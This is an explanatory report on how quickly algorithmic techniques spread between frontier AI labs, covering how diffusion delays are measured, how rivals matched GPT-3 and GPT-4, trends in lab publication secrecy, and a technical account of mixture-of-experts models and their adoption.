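# How quickly algorithmic innovations spread between frontier AI labs

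## What counts as a technique spreading, and how the delay is measured

An algorithmic innovation is a new method of designing, training or running an AI model that gives better results from the same computing power and data. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that all the leading developers now use in their language models. Other methods have stayed inside one company for months before a rival released anything similar. How quickly methods spread matters most among frontier labs, the developers whose best models are at or near the highest capability available, because they are competing for the lead.

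A lab might pull far ahead on ideas alone if its techniques stay secret, but not if useful techniques reach rivals within months. In that case, any lasting lead has to come from something else, such as more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes two views of what an early lead in artificial general intelligence would be worth. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, and the main uncertainty is how fast that happens. In the other, the leader's advantage compounds and rivals never catch up. The paper's simulations produce both outcomes, depending on whether forces such as diffusion are strong enough to damp the early lead.

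Many forecasts assume how quickly techniques spread without measuring it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models algorithmic progress as benefiting every developer, but acknowledges that this is a simplification, since a frontier company may keep some of its innovations from the rest of the industry. In that model, secrecy slows developers with less compute but does not stop them from catching up in the long run, as long as some progress is still shared.

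Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) gives a rough baseline from other industries, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. These figures cover only the time until rivals had the information, and selling a product that used it would take longer.

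### What there is to spread

Building a model takes three inputs: compute (the processing power that trains and runs it), data (the text, code and images it learns from) and algorithms (the methods for turning compute and data into a working model). Training has broadly two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then makes it a useful assistant or problem-solver, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, describes post-training as an increasing focus of work on capabilities.

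The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system, and sorts them into three categories.

- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a lab trains or how. One example is the "Chinchilla" scaling result, named after a model from Google's DeepMind: for a fixed compute budget, many labs had been building models too large and feeding them too little data.
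- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model then trains to score well with it.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word itself.

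The study's categories overlap. For example, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) appears both as a training strategy and as a way to cut running costs. The definition covers the practical recipe as well as the idea, but excludes raw datasets, the trained model and general knowledge that is already public. Including the recipe matters for dating because a lab can describe an idea in two paragraphs and withhold the months of engineering that made it work.

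Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving per year. A lab that kept a whole year of these gains to itself could match its rivals with roughly a third of their chips. No lab finds all of the field's improvements, so keeping any one of them secret gives a smaller advantage.

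### How a technique travels

A method can reach a rival lab in four ways. A lab can publish a paper or technical report that others use to rebuild the method. Researchers can share what they know when they change employers or talk to friends at other companies. A developer can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and rivals can read the architecture from the files. Outsiders can also work backwards from a new model's behavior, speed and price.

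That last route can work even when outsiders learn almost nothing about the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

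Epoch AI treats training on a rival's outputs separately from the spread of techniques. A company that trains on millions of answers from a competitor's model gains some of that model's abilities, but it does not learn how the competitor produced those abilities, so the technique has not spread.

Independent discovery is harder to classify. Two labs that read the same papers may reach the same method months apart without any contact, which from outside looks just like copying. The distinction matters a great deal for whether secrecy helps, but not for whether a lab can stay ahead, because the inventor loses its exclusive hold either way. The delays defined below count any use by a rival, however the rival got the method.

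### Five dates and three delays

A technique first works inside a lab. The first public sign of it comes later, and might be an announcement, a product that does something new or a credible leak to the press. At some point someone, not always the inventor, publishes a description full enough for others to follow. A rival releases a model that uses the technique, and eventually most of the leading labs use it. The order can vary, and when the inventor publishes a method straight away, the first public sign and the full description have the same date.

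Three delays follow from these dates:

- *Time kept secret*: the months between a technique first working inside a lab and the first public sign of it.
- *Time to first rival*: the months between the first public sign and another lab's first release that uses the technique.
- *Time to wide adoption*: the months between the first public sign and the technique's known use by at least five of eight listed labs.

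The eight labs are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The inventor counts towards the five if it is on the list. Using a fixed list keeps the comparison consistent, but it makes older techniques look slower to spread. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023, so no technique could have reached five of the eight before 2021.

An invented example shows how much depends on the starting date. Suppose Lab A finds a better training method, and events run as follows.

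| Event | Date | Months since it first worked | Months since first public sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works inside Lab A | January 2024 | 0 | – |
| Lab A releases a model that uses it, without explaining how | November 2024 | 10 | 0 |
| Lab B releases a model that uses it | March 2025 | 14 | 4 |
| Lab A publishes the method | May 2025 | 16 | 6 |
| A fifth listed lab releases a model that uses it | September 2025 | 20 | 10 |

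The time kept secret is ten months, the time to first rival is four months, and the time to wide adoption is ten months. Lab B's delay in matching the technique is four months if counted from the end of the secret period, or fourteen if counted from its start. If counted from the paper's publication, the delay is negative, because Lab B matched the technique two months before the paper came out.

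The four-month figure measures how fast a rival ships once it has something public to react to. The fourteen-month figure is closer to how long Lab A had a working method that nobody else had released, and it often matters more for whether a lab can pull ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, includes a similar lag. A firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, and a longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds.

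Even the four months include training time as well as time spent working out the method. Epoch AI notes that a company that understood a competitor's innovation on the day of release would still need a new training run, and uses three months as an illustrative length. That would leave Lab B about a month to work out what Lab A had done. Lab B may also have started earlier. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck cites no document for this and doesn't say whether they heard of the result or found it themselves. Either way, a delay measured from the paper's publication would leave out that head start.

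### Why a capability gap is something else

News coverage most often reports a different figure, the capability gap, which is how many months earlier the leading model reached the score that a follower's model has now. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, computes it the usual way, by counting the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given benchmark score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of about 4.3 months. The gap varies by benchmark, with open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

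*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The "capability gap" is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower at one moment. The "calendar lag", which this report calls the capability gap in months, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a stopped leader, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks.

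In the model, the follower's progress is the sum of its own research and what Gan calls algorithmic diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability distance each month, a little over a tenth in this scenario, and at the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Gan states that these numbers are illustrative. They come from fitting the model to an assumed six-month lag and an assumed twelve-month catch-up, not from measurements. Oddly, a follower that already knew all the leader's methods, and was behind only because it had fewer chips, would still gain from "diffusion" in this equation.

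A lab can know everything its rival knows and still be months behind on benchmarks if it uses less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer, plus an unexplained remainder. The release period represents progress shared across the field, and the developer represents a company's own advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period, while the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

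This result has two limits. The top model in the last period was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model (one trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers), so the study largely predates the gains from that technique. The developer effect also includes good datasets, skilled engineering and stronger models used as teachers, so it is not a clean measure of secret methods. Below the frontier, some developers of smaller models got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others.

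The capability gap can also understate the delay. Buck notes that developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation. If so, their scores make their algorithms look closer to the leaders' than they are. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of whether techniques have spread.

### Missing dates

Measuring the spread directly requires knowing which techniques each lab uses, and labs often do not disclose this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Without disclosure from those three, a technique that leaves no outward trace can meet the five-of-eight threshold only if Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are all found to use it, or if a leak supplies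 the missing information.

Open weights help show what architecture a model uses, but they reveal much less about training methods, which the parameters do not record. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 on the index, although both release open-weight models. Labs may also release fewer open-weight models in future. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta was backing away from its earlier commitment to open ones, though Meta was by then planning to eventually offer open versions of its next models.

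The missing dates bias the delays in predictable directions. When a lab adopts a technique without telling anyone, time to first rival and time to wide adoption look longer than they were, so those figures are upper limits, provided the date of the first public sign is right. Time kept secret often looks shorter than it was, because the earliest date outsiders can document for a technique working inside a lab is often later than the true one.

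## GPT-3 was published and GPT-4 was not: how long rivals took each time

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in a long paper that gave the model's size, architecture, training compute and mix of data. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 without any of those details. On the public record, the first rivals took roughly a year to match each model, although GPT-4 should have taken much longer if rivals needed published recipes to catch up. So much else changed between the two releases, however, that the comparison is hard to interpret.

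### The two years after GPT-3

The idea behind GPT-3 was public four months before the model. On 23 January 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls as the model grows. Given enough data and training, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of N therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and a hundredfold increase should cut it by about 30%. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and this result gave OpenAI a reason to expect that the extra spending would produce a better model.

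In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, traced how other developers matched GPT-3. The South Korean internet company Naver was the first to publicise a comparable model, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper and 16 months after the scaling laws were published. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models by the spring of 2022, from developers including Google, DeepMind, Baidu and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. None of these developers made the trained parameters widely available. In May 2022 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

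A full replication of GPT-3 may have taken Meta even longer than two years. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for an equally good model. In January 2023, he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely much weaker than GPT-3 overall.

DeepMind's Gopher shows how misleading public dates can be. DeepMind trained this 280-billion-parameter model in November and December 2020, so it had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. It did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so an observer that summer would have put DeepMind more than a year behind OpenAI.

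Most developers lacked chips rather than ideas. Cottier estimated that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries in a project of this kind (90% interval: 64% to 98%), and every developer that succeeded had about $1–10 million to spend on it. The clearest failure was that of EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that tried to replicate GPT-3 with chips lent by the cloud company CoreWeave. The chips were enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, which fell well short of GPT-3. One of EleutherAI's lead contributors thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills and lacked only the hardware. Cottier thought this was overconfident. He ranked engineering expertise as the second-biggest obstacle, because training a model across hundreds of chips takes different skills from designing one.

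Rivals who waited also paid less. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million for GPT-3 but cost Meta only about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, mainly because Meta had a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The two-year delay was therefore partly the time it took for the same experiment to become cheap enough to repeat.

### What publication was worth

These dates don't reveal how long rivals would have taken if OpenAI had published nothing. Cottier's best guess was that another developer would have found GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling laws behind them, about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He reached it in two steps, and began by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than an informed observer would have expected. He had three answers:

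- The average trend in training compute pointed to a model of GPT-3's size in about June 2022, 25 months after the real date. He gave this a weight of 30%, since the average says little about what the biggest spender will do.
- Models using ten times the trend's compute were common. On that more generous reading GPT-3 came only 2 months early. This got a weight of 50%.
- A researcher who had trained large language models guessed that GPT-3 pushed other labs in this direction about a year sooner. Cottier gave this 12-month figure a weight of 20%.

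The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. He then cut the figure to six months. A former Google engineer, Iulia Turc, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, which the compute trend did not capture. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

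The six-month figure is therefore a judgement that starts from a weighted average, and that average is sensitive to the weights. Swapping the first two weights would make it about 16 months. Cottier had better evidence that publication had some effect. Geoffrey Irving, last author on the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

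Cottier also argued that rival projects probably began after GPT-3 came out, because nobody publicised a similar model for a year, and a year is more than enough to build one. His own research weakens this argument, because it shows that labs delayed publishing finished models. He estimated that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before the paper. Evaluation and writing would have taken about three of those months, which leaves four months of avoidable delay. Gopher was published 12 months after its training finished, and the same allowance for writing leaves nine. A rival to GPT-3 could therefore have existed in 2020 without anyone outside the lab knowing.

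The evidence that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 on purpose is fairly good. A staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the model had existed for a long time before the paper and that the company had held the paper back, partly out of concern about speeding up the field. OpenAI also wrote the paper to be dull and published it without the usual blog post. This kept public interest low for about six weeks. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak until 11 July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of the model writing working code, and peaked within two weeks. Cottier could not tell whether the paper, the demonstrations or inside knowledge had prompted Google and DeepMind to act. This uncertainty matters for GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld its methods but demonstrated the model very thoroughly to the public.

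### How rivals fill in the missing parts

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper was open by later standards but omitted a good deal, including the training software. A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across many, pass intermediate results between them and keep them all busy. A team without code for this would have to write its own.

Other companies supplied the code. Nvidia released a training program called Megatron-LM in September 2019, and in 2021 its researchers and collaborators published a guide to running it on thousands of chips. Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B, AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1 and EleutherAI for its attempt. BigScience, a large volunteer collaboration with French public funding, also used it for a model called BLOOM.

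Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade". One developer has a model that nobody else can build. Other groups then publish tools, datasets, smaller models and partial accounts of their own methods, each of which removes some of the work, until several developers can build the original model although its inventor has disclosed nothing more. Cottier rated open software the strongest driver, at five out of five, followed by details accumulating across many papers at four, and open datasets and small open models at three each.

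If this is right, a lab cannot protect a model just by withholding its details. Its competitors, its chip supplier and universities would also have to withhold related work. Cottier thinks delay still helps because it makes the rest of the cascade start later.

### Chinchilla: a correction that some labs may already have had

The scaling laws of January 2020 wrongly implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, March 2022) found that model and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Chinchilla did better on nearly every test than Gopher, which used about the same compute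 but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Adoption of the result can be seen in a model's ratio of training tokens to parameters, at least when the developer discloses both numbers. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and so did Google's PaLM in April 2022 and Meta's OPT-175B in May, both of which their developers had planned or trained before the Chinchilla paper came out. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, had about 21. The documented time from the paper to the first rival model that applied its result is therefore 11 months.

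If Buck and Anders are right that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws, the true delay may have been zero. Buck and Anders also list Chinchilla among the few important secrets that a single company is known to have had, but their claim about the other two labs would mean that three developers had it. One of them published it, and the paper mainly helped everyone else. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since disclosed the size and training data of its main models, so the ratio of the two can't be used to check their claim.

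### GPT-4 and the models that matched it

According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, which is close to Cottier's estimate of the gap for GPT-3. OpenAI kept the two models secret for about the same time but disclosed much less about GPT-4 after its release.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes the model as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. All of this was standard practice by then. The report gives no other details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on whether to publish more.

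OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's methods, so outsiders can't look for them in later models and can only date when rivals reached GPT-4's scores. The usual benchmark at the time was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. The figures below are self-reported and were measured with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Public date | Months after GPT-4 | MMLU score |
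|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | – | 86.4% |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Announced December 2023, available February 2024 | 9 and 11 | 83.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 12 | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | 87.3% |

Whether Google or Anthropic caught up with GPT-4 first depends on how the models were prompted. Google's announcement led with a score of 90.0%, which it got by having Gemini Ultra write out 32 chains of reasoning for each question and then choosing the answer that enough of them agreed on. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the same procedure, so by that measure Google caught up in nine months. With the simpler prompt, Gemini Ultra fell short and Anthropic was first, after twelve months. A difference of a few tenths of a point on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that two models are equally useful, but users' votes gave a similar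 date. Claude 3 Opus took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, in late March 2024, and by then it was competing with improved versions of GPT-4.

A rival that matched GPT-4's score hadn't necessarily adopted its techniques. OpenAI reportedly built GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached the same score with a simpler design that sends every token through the whole network, but Meta used more compute to train it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

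### Did withholding the recipe lengthen the delay?

The first public match came 12 months after GPT-3 was published and between 9 and 12 months after GPT-4 was released. At least three things besides secrecy had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the similar times don't show that secrecy made no difference.

GPT-4 cost far more to train than GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 65 times as many as GPT-3's, and chips had not become 65 times cheaper. If compute was already the main obstacle for rivals in 2020, the higher cost should have lengthened the time they took to match GPT-4.

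Rivals had also become richer, more numerous and much keener to catch up, which should have shortened the delay. Anthropic did not exist when GPT-3 came out. Turc told Cottier that Google had the hardware to match GPT-3 even earlier than OpenAI, but she was unsure that anyone there would have made it a priority. By 2023, matching OpenAI clearly was a priority. The European technology news site Sifted reported that OpenAI was on course for more than $1 billion in revenue that year and that Google wanted its Gemini model to be bigger and better.

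Rivals also had three more years of published research to build on than they had when GPT-3 came out. A team starting in March 2023 could draw on Chinchilla, Megatron-LM, published accounts of learning from human feedback, and the training notes of half a dozen large models. Most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 concerned how it had combined and improved on methods that others already knew in outline.

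These effects work in different directions and nobody has measured any of them well, so the two cases can't isolate the effect of secrecy. They do give a rough upper limit on it, because even a rival with the complete recipe needs time to train a model. Cottier thought an experienced lab could have announced a GPT-3 rival about four months after the scaling-law paper, but he suspected that this was too optimistic, since Meta took four months just to get from the end of OPT-175B's training to its paper. GPT-4's first rivals took 9 to 12 months, and subtracting four suggests that OpenAI gained at most five to eight months by withholding the recipe. The real gain was probably smaller, because a training run on GPT-4's scale takes longer and the chips for it take time to buy.

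Cottier's six months for GPT-3 falls in the same range, but it is his guess at how much longer rivals would have taken if OpenAI had stayed completely silent, with no paper and no public model. OpenAI didn't do that with GPT-4, which millions of people could use.

The stronger argument for secrecy is that it may have held back weaker developers more than the leading ones. Google and Anthropic had people who could work out the steps OpenAI didn't publish, but a university or small company might not, so the lack of a detailed paper was a bigger obstacle for them. The delays in the table don't measure the effect on this group.

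### Publishing since 2023

GPT-4's report was an early example of a wider shift toward publishing less. The contrast with earlier practice is especially clear at Google. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, and only Meta and the rest of Google had more influence, according to a count by the search company Zeta Alpha, cited by Sifted.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Slashdot's extract, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), reports that the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI. One DeepMind researcher is quoted as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer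 papers for general use now." The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

The six-month embargo is shorter than the nine-month delay DeepMind added before publishing Gopher in 2021, so it is hardly a new restriction for the company's largest models. It is new in that it covers a whole class of research papers and its stated purpose is commercial. DeepMind had held Gopher back at least partly to limit harm.

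Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left DeepMind in 2025, wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He was mainly concerned with security and privacy research, which suggests that the stricter review reached well beyond training methods. Google was also late with routine documentation when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a six-page version followed three weeks later.

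The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a similar trend, with some large caveats. In the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that companies met an average of 37 of the index's 100 indicators in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

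Part of this swing comes from the method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out unpublished information and raised the scores. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, so the two years' totals aren't strictly comparable. A more basic problem for studying how techniques spread is that only seven of the 100 indicators deal with the model's properties and training methods. Most of the others cover topics like data labour, energy use, risk testing and the product's effects, and a company could lose 30 points on those without hiding anything a rival would want.

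The index therefore underrates the Chinese labs. It gives DeepSeek and Alibaba low marks, yet both still publish technical reports of a kind that OpenAI stopped producing after GPT-3. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 describes the architecture in full and gives the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and compute (about 2.8 million GPU-hours). Alibaba published a similar report on Qwen3 in 2025, and Moonshot published one on Kimi K2, describing a change to the training algorithm that kept a very large run stable. An engineer at a rival lab can learn far more from any of these than from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

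Paper counts are a limited measure of how openly AI companies publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a count by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team. They examined 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of $1 billion, counting papers up to 2025 on which a company's own researcher was first or corresponding author. More than half the companies had none. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce most of their results, and its sample of private start-ups excludes Google, Meta and Alibaba. It also gives no yearly figures by company, so it can't be used to date a change in policy.

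In 2026, concern about trade secrets extended to the outside evaluators who test models. Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what these evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

How long labs keep finished models internal is a separate matter, and the trend is less clear. Buck and Anders think that competition has shortened the wait and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after staff began using it. Buck and Anders expect the wait to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about the others. Safety concerns could also lengthen it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models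 are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies had doubts about releasing some of their newest models at all. Any new methods in those models would stay private until the models were released, unless they became public some other way.

Almost all developers now withhold details of their training data, including those that publish the most about everything else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A rival that has both the model files and the technical report still has to work out what data to train on.

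## Mixture-of-experts: a published idea that took years to be adopted

In January 2017, Google researchers published the mixture-of-experts design that OpenAI reportedly later used for GPT-4. Each token passes through only part of the network, so a developer can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Although the design was public, more than six years passed before a lab other than Google released a leading model that used it, and about seven before most of the eight listed labs had one.

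### How the design works

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token on its own. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that decides which of them each token uses. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe the steps for Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral:

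1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and keeps two.
3. A softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one.
4. Only the chosen experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

As a formula:

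y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ) and s = x · W

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums run over the k chosen experts. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

The word "expert" is a little misleading. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in a subject and found no obvious pattern. Biology papers and philosophy papers went to nearly the same mix of experts, while the indentation in computer code always went to the same ones.

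Without correction, the router tends to send almost all tokens to a few experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), who introduced the modern version of the design in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that this imbalance reinforces itself because the experts chosen most often learn faster, so the router chooses them even more. The usual remedy is an extra training penalty called an auxiliary loss. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used the penalty α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight experts, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 if all are used equally and 8 if every token goes to one expert with full certainty. They set α to 0.01, which kept the experts in use without interfering much with the main task of predicting text. They also capped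 the number of tokens each expert could process per batch, and any tokens over the cap skipped the layer.

### What it saves and what it doesn't

Mixtral's published dimensions show where the saving comes from. One expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 32 layers come to 45 billion, and attention and the vocabulary add less than 2 billion, for a total of 47 billion. A token uses only two experts per layer, so it passes through about 13 billion. (The "8x7B" in the name suggests 56 billion, but the experts share one set of attention parameters.)

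DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a much more extreme case. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three have 256 experts to choose from and one more that every token uses. Each expert has only 44 million parameters, but together they hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion. A token uses nine experts in each of these layers, which totals 23 billion parameters, and the rest of the network brings this to 37 billion.

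| | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 47 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 13 billion | 37 billion |
| Active share | 28% | 5.5% |
| Memory for all parameters, at 16 bits each | about 87 GB | about 1,250 GB |
| Memory for a dense model with the same active parameters | about 24 GB | about 69 GB |

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that sends every token through the whole network). In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model still scored higher on most benchmarks, including MMLU (87.1% against 84.4%). The two companies also used different data and training methods, so the design alone doesn't explain the result. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024)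 made a fairer comparison at a smaller scale in *DeepSeekMoE*. They trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the same 2 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, and it performed about as well with 40% of the computation.

The design doesn't save memory, because the next token might need any of the experts and so all of them have to stay loaded. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the DeepSeek-V3 figure in the table, which is about 18 times what a dense model using the same compute per token would need.

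Mixture-of-experts also adds communication, because a large model's experts sit on many different chips, and at every layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Moving data took about as long as calculating in V3's training until DeepSeek ran the two at the same time, limited each token to experts on four machines, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to move data. DeepSeek's smallest setup for generating text with V3 uses 320 GPUs. A company with millions of users can keep that many chips busy, but someone running a model for a small office can't, and might be better off with a dense model.

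### From the 2017 paper to wide use

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the basic idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, in which every expert ran on every input, so adding experts saved no computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only a few experts on each input. Their best models beat the previous record on a standard language-modelling test, with as little as 6% of the computation. However, these were recurrent networks, which the transformer replaced soon afterwards.

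Google researchers then moved the design into transformers. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The model translated better than their best dense model and took less than a tenth of the chip time to train. In January 2021, Fedus and colleagues simplified the router to send each token to a single expert. Their models reached a given quality up to seven times faster than a comparable dense model, and they scaled the design to over a trillion parameters.

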